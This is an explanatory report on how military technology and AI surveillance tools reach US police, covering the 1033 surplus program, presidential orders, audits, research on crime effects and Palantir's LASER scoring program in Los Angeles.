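# How military AI reaches domestic policing and surveillance

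## What does it mean for military technology to reach the police?

Police, border and immigration agencies use many tools that armed forces or intelligence services paid for or used first. One is Gotham, a data-analysis platform that the US company Palantir released in 2008. Early users in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars used it to try to predict attacks with improvised explosives. Hundreds of US police departments can now use it to analyze data on where civilians have been, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Military contractors find big profits in war-to-homeland pipeline*.

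People have argued for decades about the transfer of military equipment to police, mostly over armored cars and rifles. Artificial intelligence changes the argument somewhat, because software that matches faces or ranks people for arrest costs almost nothing to copy and is harder for the public to see than an armored car. Police who want these tools say that they save lives and that a drone, for instance, can reach an emergency before a patrol car. Critics answer that using equipment made to fight enemies leads police to treat the public as enemies.

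### Devices, products and methods

The phrase "military technology" covers three kinds of thing in this debate, and people often answer a complaint about one with facts about another.

Sometimes the military transfers an object or a program to the police. For example, a sheriff's office applies for an armored vehicle that the army no longer needs and receives it. The military can attach conditions to the transfer, keep legal ownership and ask for the item back.

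In other cases, a company sells police a product, or the core of one, that it built for armed forces or intelligence agencies. This is vendor reuse, and Gotham is one example. Another is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that US forces have used for reconnaissance and lethal strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2022, US Customs and Border Protection gave the Reaper's maker, General Atomics, a contract worth up to $528 million. In 2025, the agency flew Reapers over Los Angeles to support federal operations during protests there. The Pentagon cannot recall products sold this way because it did not supply them.

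Military methods and ways of thinking can also reach the police without any equipment. Los Angeles police formed the first SWAT (special weapons and tactics) team in 1967. The idea came from John Nelson, a former marine who had served in an elite reconnaissance unit in Vietnam and based the police squad on it. A later example is "find, fix, finish", the cycle that US special operations forces used against insurgent networks in Iraq. They identified a person, located them, captured or killed them, and then searched the seized phones and papers for the next name. A police unit can follow the same cycle with a spreadsheet and some phone records, ending in an arrest. Because no equipment changes hands, the method doesn't appear in a budget, and a ban on army surplus doesn't prevent its use.

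### A test of military origin

Vendors like to call a product "battle-tested" and so do the product's opponents, which means the label proves little by itself. Three questions do better:

1. Who paid for the development?
2. Who used it first?
3. What did anyone change before police got it?

The assumptions built into a military tool may matter most when it reaches the police, though they get the least attention. Designers of a battlefield tool can assume that it will watch foreigners and that no judge will have to approve each use. Those assumptions stay in the design unless someone reworks the tool for police.

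Cell-site simulators are a clear example of military technology reaching the police. These devices imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them, which lets the operator identify or locate the phones. The best known is the Stingray, made by the Harris Corporation. Criminal Legal News cites a 2016 Daily Dot investigation, which found that Harris developed the original with the Pentagon and federal intelligence agencies, which were also early buyers. The Intercept reports that Harris trademarked the name in 2003 and that the military, intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement had the device before local police did. According to an interview in Scientific American's *What Is the Big Secret Surrounding Stingray Surveillance?*, Harris filled the military and intelligence markets, turned to federal agencies working inside the country, and then found an untapped market in state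 and local police. Baltimore's police began using the devices in 2007 and New York's in 2008.

The Stingray that police received still picks up every phone in range. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that police who drive around with one can pick up dozens or hundreds of bystanders' phones. Most of the evidence suggests that the Stingray is a case of military technology reaching the police, though some of the evidence about who paid is second-hand. The FBI was also using a similar device called Triggerfish by the mid-1990s, so federal agents were not far behind the soldiers.

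Facial recognition is only partly a military technology. The US Defense Department paid for influential early research and test data in the 1990s, but the large jump in accuracy came later, from commercial laboratories that trained neural networks on enormous numbers of photographs from the web. Nor did the military clearly use it first. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, started its face-matching program in 2001, before US troops were scanning the faces and irises of people they stopped in Iraq. Police also changed the technology considerably, since they search mugshots and driver's license photographs, whereas soldiers search lists of insurgents.

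License plate readers did not come to the police from the military. The Police Scientific Development Branch, a British government laboratory that worked for the police, invented them in 1976, and their early uses were in police work, such as catching stolen cars.

Plate readers can still do harm despite that negative result. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, writes that Flock, which sells plate readers to US police, promised a tool for reading plates but built one that can track dissenters. This is function creep, the spread of a tool from its approved purpose to others, and it can happen to any tool, whether or not it came from the military.

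A powerful device's military origin may speed its spread into routine policing, because a grave threat is a good reason to buy it, but police deal with ordinary crime every day. The Illinois state police, for example, asked for an exception from procurement rules so they could buy Harris equipment covertly. Techdirt's *Stingray Documents Show Law Enforcement Using 'Terrorism' To Obtain Equipment* (2014) recounts that the purchase request itemized all of it under "Homeland Security", although the equipment was for fighting ordinary crime. In March 2013, the police department in Tacoma, Washington, asked a city board to approve a Harris contract for its bomb squad, citing improvised explosives, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site.

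### Traffic in both directions

A technology is dual-use if it suits both military and civilian purposes. Most of the AI in this field is dual-use, and a good part of it started on the civilian side. Skydio's first product, for example, was a consumer camera drone that followed its owner down a ski slope or a bike trail, and the army and the police became customers later, although Responsible Statecraft lists the company's drones among the war-tested products coming home. Skydio drones have been used in combat in Gaza and Ukraine, and more than 1,000 US law enforcement and security agencies use them.

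Fingerprinting has moved from colonial to police to military use, so which kind of technology it is depends on where its history starts. British officials worked out its practical use in colonial India, and Scotland Yard adopted it in 1901. Police forces around the world followed, and the FBI built a national database. In the early 2000s, the US military built a similar database to hold the prints of people it detained in Iraq and Afghanistan.

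Some new systems are developed for military and civilian use at the same time. STEADFAST, a Dutch research project, is developing drone swarms for both military and first-responder operations. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report from the project, Longo (2026) treats dual use as a design question. Longo writes that data, algorithms and categories all move between civil and military uses, so designers have to build in limits from the start. A face-matching algorithm can move between these uses without much harm, but a category such as "threat" means something different to a soldier than it should to a police officer, and it can move along with the code.

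Military technology reaches police in the United States by four main routes. The 1033 program, named after a section of a 1996 law, gives police surplus military equipment, and federal grants help them buy more. Companies sell to both the military and the police, the vendor reuse described above. Fusion centers, the state or local offices where police, federal agencies and sometimes companies pool and analyze intelligence, pass on information and methods for handling it. The armed forces sometimes help directly with aircraft, equipment or people, within the limits of the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids using them to enforce domestic law unless Congress has authorized it.

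### The boomerang thesis and its rival

Many critics see this as part of a pattern, known as the boomerang thesis, in which a state develops methods for controlling people abroad, where few rules restrain it, and later uses them on its own citizens. The poet and politician Aimé Césaire gave an early version in *Discourse on Colonialism* (1950), which traced European fascism back to colonial violence. Césaire's phrase was *choc en retour*, a shock in return, and "boomerang" came from the translation. The French philosopher Michel Foucault took up the idea in a Paris lecture on 4 February 1976, saying that colonization had "a considerable boomerang effect on the mechanisms of power in the West".

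Foucault did little to work this out in detail, but the geographer Stephen Graham did more to apply it to cities. In *Foucault's boomerang*, an openDemocracy essay, Graham points to Israeli drones in the hands of police in North America, Europe and East Asia, and to security companies that work both in war zones and at the Olympics. He also traces a shoot-to-kill policy against suicide bombers from Tel Aviv to London, where police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, who was not a bomber, in July 2005. BLDGBLOG's *Cities Under Siege* quotes the phrase from Graham's book of the same name that best fits AI: the spread of "military ideas of tracking, identification and targeting" into everyday life.

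The economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall proposed a mechanism with four channels, which they restated in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018). First, intervening abroad shifts power to the central government. Second, it teaches the people who take part how to control a population. Third, those people come home and use these skills in jobs in government or at security companies. Fourth, war funds tools that make control cheaper, and the tools remain after the war ends. Nelson and the Los Angeles SWAT team are one of their examples.

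Coyne and Hall also argue that methods used abroad are less likely to be brought home when citizens can see them and would object to them. King Leopold's agents mutilated people in the Congo, for example, but nobody brought that practice to Belgium. Methods that citizens cannot easily see are much more likely to be brought home, which is a reason to expect more trouble from surveillance software than from armored vehicles. Coyne and Hall claim that the change is hard to reverse, not that it is permanent.

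A strong rival explanation is that police and armies buy similar tools because they have similar problems. Both need to find one person among many and to know who is inside a building before they go in. If so, the army often gets the tools first only because it has more money, and police would have ended up with much the same equipment without a war.

The disagreement between the two explanations is clearest among historians of policing. In *Policing Empires*, the sociologist Julian Go argues that the militarization of police in Britain and the United States was an effect of empire from the start. In a 2023 post on the blog Page 99 Test, he writes that police drew on the methods and weapons of colonial police and imperial armies to deal with people they saw as racial threats. The evidence is good for the early twentieth century. August Vollmer, the most famous American police reformer of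 that time, had fought in the Philippines and constantly referred to it, according to History News Network's *Yes, American Police Act Like Occupying Armies. They Literally Studied Their Tactics*. Vollmer and other veterans introduced mobile patrols, field communications and marksmanship training. An essay on Bunk adds pin maps to the list and reports that Vollmer told officers to use "military science" and described their task as a war on "the enemies of society".

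The thesis is weaker for earlier periods, as the police historian Wilbur Miller, who admires the book, points out in a 2025 review, *Julian Go, Policing Empires*. New York's first police force, in 1844, was armed and uniformed, but anti-immigrant politicians created it to control the Irish. Voters voted them out within a year, and the force that followed had at first neither uniforms nor weapons. When New York's police became more military again in the 1850s, Miller sees a reaction to police inefficiency and fear of crime. The case for colonial roots is stronger in London, since Robert Peel and the first two police commissioners all had experience in Ireland, but Miller thinks agitation for the vote may have mattered more than race. He prefers a milder term that Go also uses, "feedback", because officials change a method each time they move it.

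Both explanations predict that military and police technology will resemble each other, so the resemblances that make up a good part of Graham's essay can't tell the two apart in a modern case. Dates help, because a tool that police had before the army did cannot have come from a war. A person, contract or shipment that someone can trace between the military and the police helps more. Comparing countries would also help. If police in states that rarely fight abroad buy the same tools at about the same time, war was probably not the cause. Features left over from military use are evidence for the boomerang, such as a phone tracker that collects data from a whole street because soldiers never needed it to be more selective.

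By these standards the Stingray supports the boomerang thesis, with a traceable seller and roughly the right dates. The recent boom in police drones seems to fit the rival explanation better, because the sudden increase came after a change in domestic regulation, whatever had happened in Ukraine. US police need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration to send out drones as first responders. Lipton (2026), writing on Techdirt, reports that the agency granted 976 of these waivers between 2018 and April 2025, when it simplified the process, and more than that in the following ten months.

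The answer affects which controls are worth having. If the boomerang thesis is right, closing a channel, such as a surplus program, should leave police with less of the technology. If the rival view is right, police will buy a commercial substitute within a year or two, and only rules about use will make much difference.

The evidence can also make a military link look stronger or weaker than it is. Graham compares the security zones around London's financial district with Baghdad's Green Zone, which US forces set up in 2003. London could not have copied the Green Zone, because it put its own cordon, the "ring of steel", around the district in 1993, after bombings by the Irish Republican Army. But the nickname came from Belfast, where the authorities had fenced off the city center in the 1970s, with British soldiers on the streets.

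## How does surplus military equipment reach police, and have limits on it worked?

Hardly any of the equipment police get through the surplus program is AI, but the program provides the best evidence on whether closing a route from the military to the police leaves police with less military technology. Two presidents have narrowed the program, a third has twice widened it again, and the government publishes lists of what it hands out.

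In the defense act for fiscal years 1990 and 1991, Congress first let the Defense Department give police spare equipment for use against drugs. Section 1033 of the 1997 act made the arrangement permanent and added counter-terrorism as a purpose. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies the armed forces and disposes of what they no longer need, runs the program from an office in Battle Creek, Michigan.

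### From depot to police station

Before a sheriff can get a Humvee, the state must be in the program, which means the governor has appointed a coordinator and the state has signed an agreement with DLA. The sheriff then signs a matching plan with the coordinator.

When a military unit turns in a Humvee, the vehicle enters a 42-day disposal cycle. Other military units have first claim for the first 14 days, but a sheriff's office can also file a request in that period, explaining who will use the vehicle and for what. If the state coordinator approves, staff in Battle Creek review the request again and check it against limits on how much one agency may hold. *DOD Excess Property* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the main limits as one gun of each type per officer and one Humvee for every three officers. A sheriff's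 office with 30 officers could therefore hold ten Humvees. Officials told GAO that most refusals happened because another agency had already received the item.

Humvees, rifles, aircraft, night-vision goggles and bomb-disposal robots are controlled property, meaning that the Defense Department still owns them and can recall them. To get controlled property, a police agency must by law certify that a local governing body has agreed, that the agency has published rules for using the equipment, and that it trains its staff every year. The agency pays nothing for a Humvee but has to pay for shipping and upkeep. According to the Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* (LESO is the Law Enforcement Support Office), vehicles and aircraft are stripped of military technology, such as communications equipment, before police get them.

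Uncontrolled property is whatever DLA would sell to the general public, such as desks, tents, digital cameras and computers. It made up 92 percent of the property issued in 2019. Until recently, police became its owners after a year, and DLA then stopped tracking it.

After delivery, DLA mostly checks that controlled property is still there. Each state has to certify a full inventory every year, and DLA staff visit every state every two years to inspect a sample, mostly guns. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Excess Property Issued Through the Department of Defense* (2020) reports that DLA had restricted three states and 79 agencies since fiscal year 2017, for reasons that included missing weapons and theft. A sheriff's office that no longer needs its Humvee must return it at its own expense.

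### What police have received

DLA's *LESO Public Information* puts transfers since the program began at more than $8.4 billion, including $164 million in fiscal year 2025. About 6,300 agencies were taking part in February 2025. The dollar figures overstate what the equipment is worth now, because they record what the military first paid, sometimes decades ago. According to the Inspector General, DLA sells uncontrolled surplus to the public for about 4 to 6 percent of that price. At that rate the 2025 transfers would have sold for less than $10 million, though armored vehicles have no such market, and DLA destroys any that nobody in government wants.

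The share of transferred equipment that is weapons depends on what is counted. DLA says small arms make up less than 2 percent of all the equipment it has ever transferred, and tactical vehicles less than 1 percent. That total includes ordinary items such as desks and sleeping bags. The Inspector General counted only what was still on DLA's books in May 2020, which excludes most uncontrolled property because police owned it by then.

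| Property on DLA's books, May 2020 | Number | Original cost | Share of items | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 75,227 | $26.9 million | 13% | 1% |
| Humvees | 2,885 | $218.9 million | 0.5% | 12% |
| Mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) | 1,105 | $748 million | 0.2% | 42% |
| Bomb-disposal robots | 1,140 | $78.4 million | 0.2% | 4% |
| Airplanes and helicopters | 391 | $208.2 million | 0.1% | 12% |
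| Everything on the books | 573,343 | $1.8 billion | | |

Guns were about an eighth of the items but cost very little, while some 1,100 MRAPs, trucks built to survive roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, accounted for two-fifths of the money. The number of guns seems to have dropped since. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in DLA's magazine, reports about 40,000 small arms on loan, a little over half of the 2020 figure, although the two counts may not cover the same agencies.

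Sensors are harder to count. GAO mentions night-vision goggles and thermal imaging equipment among the controlled items, but DLA's summary gives no totals for them, so a total requires adding up the state spreadsheets. Most of the robots are remote-controlled machines that officers use to inspect suspected bombs. DLA does not distribute armed drones, and the law has prohibited it from doing so since 2021.

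### Federal help with buying new equipment

Police who want new equipment rather than surplus can use the 1122 program, named after a section of the defense act for fiscal year 1994. It lets state and local police buy equipment through federal contracts, at federally negotiated prices, for counter-drug, homeland security and emergency work. The police spend their own money and own what they buy, so the Pentagon cannot recall it. The government does not publish spreadsheets of these purchases as it does for the 1033 program, so it is hard to say how much police buy this way.

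The federal government also helps police with cash. The Department of Homeland Security gives out roughly $1 billion a year through its Homeland Security Grant Program, and by law at least a quarter of the main grants must go to police work against terrorism. The Justice Department offers Justice Assistance Grants and separate community policing grants, known as COPS. Putman (2026), in *DOJ unveils $700M in COPS grants*, reports that the June 2026 round covers hiring officers, school safety and officer wellness as well as technology. Only part of that money will buy equipment, but the whole round is more than four times the original price of all the surplus police received in 2025.

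AI software almost never reaches police as surplus. The military usually licenses software rather than owns it, and a license does not normally let the army pass its copy on to a sheriff. A truck still drives after the army replaces it, but an old version of a program stops getting updates and may lose access to the servers and data it depends on. DLA hands over surplus as is, with no support afterward. The closest the program usually comes to supplying AI is hardware such as the 38 surplus laptops that the Inspector General found police in Selmer, Tennessee, had acquired.

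Grants suit software much better than surplus transfers do, because a grant can pay for a subscription. Police can also combine the two, and a Justice Department official encouraged state coordinators to do so at DLA's national seminar in May 2026, according to *36 states attend LESO seminar in Battle Creek* (Joy, 2026). A department could get a truck free from the army and use a grant to pay for cameras to put on it. DLA's public records would list the truck, at least for a while, but not the cameras or the software that analyzes their images.

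### Ten years of orders

In August 2014, police in Ferguson, Missouri, confronted protesters with armored vehicles and military-style rifles after an officer killed Michael Brown. The following January, President Obama signed Executive Order 13688, which covered equipment bought with federal grants as well as military surplus. A working group drew up one list of banned equipment and another of equipment that police could have only with a detailed justification. The banned list included tracked armored vehicles, armed aircraft, guns of .50 caliber or more, grenade launchers, bayonets and camouflage uniforms.

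The Pentagon's own rules already barred most of this equipment. DLA says it had only ever given police three of the banned types and had recalled all of them by April 2016: 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. Those 1,887 items were equivalent to about half a percent of the almost 390,000 controlled items that, according to GAO, law enforcement agencies received from 2013 to 2015. Police kept their MRAPs because the ban covered tracked vehicles and MRAPs have wheels. Drones were on the list of items that required a justification, and surveillance software was on neither list.

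Congress wrote part of President Obama's order into law in the defense act for fiscal year 2016. The act requires local approval, published rules and yearly training, and these requirements were still in force after President Trump revoked the order in August 2017. DLA then offered tracked vehicles and bayonets again, but not grenade launchers, which it had stopped issuing in 1999.

The defense act for fiscal year 2021 went further and banned the transfer of bayonets, weaponized tracked vehicles, weaponized drones, and grenades other than stun and flash-bang types. It also required training in de-escalation and citizens' constitutional rights. When DLA searched for equipment covered by the new ban, it found 63 bayonets at five agencies.

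President Biden's Executive Order 14074, in May 2022, restored Obama's limits and added silencers to the banned items. DLA recalled 240 silencers for destruction. To get an armored vehicle, an agency had to notify the public and certify that it would use the vehicle only for disasters, active shooters, rescues or terrorism. The order addressed face recognition and predictive algorithms mainly by commissioning a study. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Silencers became available again, and on 5 February DLA told the states that the extra conditions were over, including those on long-range acoustic devices, which are loudspeakers powerful enough to hurt people.

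Each of the two restrictive orders lasted less than three years. The statutory limits have lasted, but they mostly ban equipment the military had already stopped giving away. Under all of these limits, police could still get MRAPs and rifles, which the program is best known for.

A department that loses access can also buy equipment elsewhere, as the rival to the boomerang thesis would predict. DLA suspended the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, after it could not account for 20 of the 200 weapons it had received. The sheriff, Joe Arpaio, said this made no difference, because the office could pay for weapons with anti-racketeering funds and confiscated drug money. DLA's FAQ lists federal grants, shares of seized assets and the commercial market as other sources of military-style equipment. Obama's and Biden's orders covered grants but could not stop departments from spending their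 own money. California requires local approval of military equipment from any source, including equipment that departments buy with their own money.

### What has happened since April 2025

Trump's Executive Order 14288, signed on 28 April 2025, is the first of these orders to call for more transfers. It gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense 90 days to "increase the provision of excess military and national security assets" to help local police (White House, 2025). Lopez (2025) argued in *Trump's Vision for Policing Comes into Focus* that the administration was pushing for militarized, unaccountable policing. Smart Cities Dive reported that Christopher Wellborn, president of a national association of defense lawyers, called the order's approach a recipe for "escalating tensions and eroding trust".

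DLA's response has been mostly administrative. It sent the Pentagon seven proposals, and Joy describes three that are now in effect:

- Since August 2025, police requests have come ahead of those from the other special programs that share the early window, such as the one for firefighters. The military still chooses first.
- Since October 2025, police have owned uncontrolled commercial goods, such as pickup trucks and bulldozers, from the day they get them. Some Humvee models are an exception.
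- In March 2026, DLA gave a local police agency full ownership of surplus guns for the first time. The sheriff's office in Alpena County, Michigan, got two. The police in Clawson, Michigan, got 17 in April.

The most important change is that DLA is giving police departments the guns outright. It is using Michigan, where 166 departments hold surplus guns, as a trial for a wider rollout. Larry Goerge, the state's coordinator, told Joy that departments could now treat these weapons like any others they had bought, without having to report damage or modifications. This saves small departments a good deal of paperwork, but it also ends the Pentagon's power to recall the guns. Obama and Biden both used recalls to get equipment back.

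It is too early to say whether more equipment is moving. DLA reports a significant jump in the share of police requests that succeed, but fiscal year 2025 ended before most of these changes. That year's total of $164 million is close to the recent average, based on the difference between the Inspector General's running total from 2020 and DLA's current one. It is far below the $449 million of 2013, when the military was returning from Iraq and Afghanistan with surplus equipment. The supply of surplus may well matter more than any presidential order.

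### What the auditors found

In late 2016, GAO investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, gave it a website, an address and a headcount, and applied to join the program. DLA staff asked for corrections and for the statute that had created the agency, so the investigators made one up and presented it as part of the US Code. DLA approved the application in early 2017 without speaking to anyone.

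The investigators then requested equipment, and within a week they had approval for more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, infrared illuminators, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. GAO warned that commercially available parts could make some of these items lethal. An investigator used fake credentials to collect everything from three DLA sites, and staff at two of them did not check identification. One site handed over 51 illuminators instead of the 48 requested.

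This tested the weaker of the two application routes. Federal agencies apply directly to DLA, while local police departments must go through a state coordinator, who would probably notice an application from a town that doesn't exist. But federal agencies had received a third of the controlled items in the previous three years. DLA accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. GAO later recorded that DLA's inspector general tested the fixes with seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged them effective.

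In the 2020 audit, the Inspector General's team examined 15 agencies in Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee and found that 14 held property that was not supporting police work. Thetford Township in Michigan had three officers and had received property from 144 requests, including two Humvees, ten aircrew helmets and four pieces of excavating equipment. The Selmer police, with 18 officers, had received property from 1,912 requests. A department official told the auditors that about 80 percent of it had gone unused and that the department had asked for extra because it was free. The department had collected 30 generators for use in a disaster and let them deteriorate. Police in Lawrenceburg, Tennessee, raised $43,324 in about five months by selling surplus.

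These findings give the impression that police were hoarding equipment more than acting like soldiers. Fifteen agencies in three states can't represent the whole country, but the cause the auditors identified applies everywhere: DLA's reviewers checked whether guns were present, not whether anybody used the equipment. In Tennessee's latest review, the reviewers visited 28 of 246 agencies. One of the 14 agencies with idle property was the Alpena County sheriff's office, which six years later became the first agency to own its surplus guns.

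DLA agreed to enforce its quantity limits but has apparently not finished doing so. In DLA's *Property Allocation Research* (2026), a software change request filed in February, the program's staff cite the 2020 audit and ask for a systematic way to stop agencies from getting more than their share, because staff lack a clear view of past and current transfers.

### The police case, and the effect on crime

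Police who use the program mostly defend it on practical grounds. Three-quarters of the participating agencies had 50 or fewer full-time officers in 2016, and about 30 percent of the state and local ones had ten or fewer. A department that small can't buy a helicopter or a truck that drives through floodwater. The sheriff's office in Knox County, Tennessee, told the Inspector General that it used surplus helicopters for search and rescue as well as drug operations, and the one in Allegan County, Michigan, credited its MRAP with ending a standoff and protecting officers and civilians. During an ice storm in early 2026, police in Adamsville, Tennessee, used a surplus military vehicle to travel roads that were otherwise impassable, according to DLA. Taxpayers have already paid for the equipment, as a speaker said at a 2017 U.S. House hearing on the GAO test, and it would often be scrapped otherwise.

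Studies of crime can't settle the whole argument, because they don't measure how useful the equipment is in an emergency such as an ice storm. But supporters have also claimed that the equipment reduces crime, and for a few years the evidence seemed to support them.

The best-known study is *Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?* (2017), by the economists Bove and Gavrilova. Departments may ask for armored vehicles because crime is already getting worse, so the study relied on two facts that have little to do with local crime. Police get more surplus when the military has been spending more, and some counties receive it often while others hardly ever do. If crime falls further in the frequent recipients whenever the national supply rises, the equipment is a plausible cause. Bove and Gavrilova found that the equipment reduced street-level crime at a low cost, probably by deterring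 people. They estimated that a 10 percent rise in military aid reduced crime by about six crimes per 100,000 people. The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard site that summarizes research for reporters, warned that the paper might disappoint the program's critics.

In a companion paper in the same journal, Matthew Harris and colleagues estimated the equipment's effects partly from each county's distance to the depots that distribute it. They found fewer assaults on officers, fewer citizen complaints, more drug arrests and no rise in suspect deaths. When Trump revoked Obama's order that summer, the Justice Department cited both papers in its justification.

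Also in 2017, the political scientist Casey Delehanty and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about deaths. They studied counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire from 2006 to 2014. Their model predicted 0.29 killings by police per county per year where police had received no equipment, and 0.66 where they had received the most. To check that the equipment wasn't just going to more dangerous places, they also counted the dogs that police killed, and that number rose with the amount of equipment too. Boing Boing's *Quantifying the additional killings commited by cops when they get military weapons* (2017) quotes their prediction that Obama's recall "should result in less violent behavior". Four small or thinly populated states are limited evidence, and the 0.66 figure describes an extreme county.

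All of this work depended on knowing which police had which equipment, and when. The crime studies used records that DLA released in 2014 after a freedom of information request. Those records in effect listed what agencies held at that moment. If a department got an armored vehicle in 2006 and returned it in 2011, the 2014 list would omit it, and a researcher would record the department as never having had it.

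The political scientist Anna Gunderson and her co-authors ran into this when they tried to repeat the crime studies and got very different results. They spent a year working out why, Gunderson told Criminal Legal News. Comparing lists from 2014 and 2018, they saw equipment disappear from some departments' inventories and appear in others' during a period when police could not lawfully have acquired it. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (Gunderson, Cohen, Schiff and colleagues, 2020) then used more detailed audit data and found no evidence that the equipment reduces crime. Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* (2020) attributes the earlier findings to unreliable data.

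Kenneth Lowande of the University of Michigan published a separate study on the same day, with the strongest design of the group. According to Techdirt's *Two Studies Show Giving Military Gear To Cops Doesn't Result In Lower Crime Rates*, Lowande analyzed 3.8 million archived inventory records and showed that most of the variation in what police held came from sources earlier researchers had not observed. Lowande then used Obama's recall as an experiment, because several hundred departments had to return equipment while others kept similar equipment, often for arbitrary reasons. If the equipment protected anyone, crime or attacks on officers should have risen in the departments that lost it, but Lowande found essentially no difference.

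The result is good evidence that the recall did no harm, but the recall was small, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if police also gave back their MRAPs and rifles. On present evidence, the claim that surplus equipment cuts crime has failed a fair test. The critics' strongest claim, that the equipment makes police kill more people, has not yet been fairly tested. The University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) notes that the same data problems affect studies that link the equipment to police violence.

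Tom Clark of Emory, one of Gunderson's co-authors, concluded that governments that experiment with policy should also require the reporting analysts need to judge it, according to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020). DLA's trial in Michigan would probably reduce that reporting, because surplus guns should drop out of the inventory that made Lowande's study possible once a department owns them. The inventory never included software that police buy with grants.

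## How do companies sell battlefield tools to police?

Police buy most of their software, often from vendors reusing tools they built for other customers, such as the military. This reuse tends to follow the same steps whatever the product is.

Government money, such as a research grant, an investment or a large early order, first pays for development that no police department could afford. The company then adapts the product for police, for example by connecting it to arrest records instead of battlefield reports.

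Next, the company offers police a trial. Drone makers run extensive pilot programs for police and border agencies, according to Responsible Statecraft. A free trial rarely needs a council vote, and if a trial does cost money, a federal grant or a private donor may cover it. In Los Angeles, the crime-forecasting company PredPol gave the police its software for free, and Justice Department grants paid for a program that relied on Palantir. In February 2026, the city's police commission accepted a $2.1 million donation for drones.

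The last step is a full contract. A city normally has to advertise a large purchase and compare bids, but a shared contract lets it skip that. One public body holds a competition, and other governments can then buy from the winner on the same terms. Sourcewell, a public agency in Minnesota, does this for governments across the country. The arrangement makes sense for a small department that can't spend months on a tender. But the body that holds the competition compares prices and suppliers without asking whether people in other cities want the product.

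A department can also skip bidding by declaring that only one company can do the work. A trial makes that easier to argue, because staff already know the product and their data is in it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a Palantir customer for over a decade, gave the company a $30 million contract without bidding in April 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* reports that ICE called Palantir the only source that could deliver without unacceptable delays.

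Pilots and no-bid deals don't always lead to larger contracts. London's police were already using Palantir software in a pilot to detect misconduct by their own officers, and in 2026 they wanted a £50 million contract to automate intelligence analysis. The mayor's office blocked it in June because the force had seriously considered only one supplier, according to London Assembly's *Questions over "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules* (2026). Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* reports that the office then extended the pilot for 12 months while the force held an open competition, so Palantir will compete with its software already in place. In New York, the police gave up a planned no-bid contract with Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance company, in October 2026 after lawmakers and privacy advocates objected, according to Israel National News'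 *NYPD scraps planned deal with Israeli surveillance firm following pressure on Mamdani* (2026).

Critics in both cities could object because they knew about the deal before anyone signed it. Often, critics do not know in advance. A single office hands out surplus equipment and publishes who has it, but nobody keeps a similar list for software. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, so a researcher has to ask each one, and a vendor may have marked parts of the contract as trade secrets. After a free trial, there may be no contract to ask for. Palantir worked with the New Orleans police from 2012, and the arrangement drew little notice until Type Investigations (2018) reported on it.

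Even complete accounts can mislead about what a police program costs. Los Angeles spent $899,550 on its Palantir-based program, LASER, between 2010 and 2018. That figure excludes the Palantir applications LASER relied on, which cost about $1.8 million a year from a different budget and had many other uses. Both figures are in the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), which exists only because the department's civilian overseers ordered it.

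### Palantir and the LASER program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Palantir's founders wanted to use PayPal's fraud-detection methods against terrorists. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, put in $2 million and helped the company find defense customers, according to Built In's *Inside Palantir*. Because intelligence money paid for part of the development and troops in Iraq and Afghanistan were using the product before most police did, Palantir is a fairly clear example of vendor reuse.

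Gotham mostly brings together records that an agency already holds or can get, so that one search covers them all. In *Palantir's Surveillance Service for Law Enforcement* (2019), the security expert Bruce Schneier summarizes a police user manual that the news site Motherboard obtained. He writes that an officer with a person's name can find their email addresses, phone numbers, current and past addresses, bank accounts and Social Security number. If the name is linked to a license plate, plate-reader data can show where the car has been. Police had to connect different databases from the ones soldiers used, but the basic method of starting with a person and pulling in everything known about them did not need to change.

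The Los Angeles Police Department used Gotham for LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), a program it designed with the research firm Justice & Security Strategies. LASER started in the department's Newton area in September 2011 and covered 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. One part of the program sent patrols to places with a lot of gun crime, and the other targeted individuals.

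Analysts in each area read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone. They picked out people who seemed connected to guns or violence, looked them up in Palantir and gave them points:

- 5 for being in a gang
- 5 for being on parole or probation
- 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun
- 5 for any violent crime on their record
- 1 for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

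The 12 people with the most points became the area's "chronic offenders". Palantir produced a bulletin on each one, with a photograph, address, cars and recent police contacts. The approved wording said that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. If one of the 12 went to jail, the next person on the list took their place.

The list resembles the military's "find, fix, finish", and one of the program's written aims was to "extract offenders" from neighborhoods, which it compared to laser surgery. However, nobody has shown that the designers copied the military. The scoring was simple enough to do by hand, and Palantir made it faster to look people up and maintain the lists in many areas at once.

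The early results looked very good. Newton had 36 homicides in 2011 and 16 in 2012. But Justice & Security Strategies, which did the evaluation, had helped design LASER and received $413,142 of the grant money. The evaluation also covered one area over a short period.

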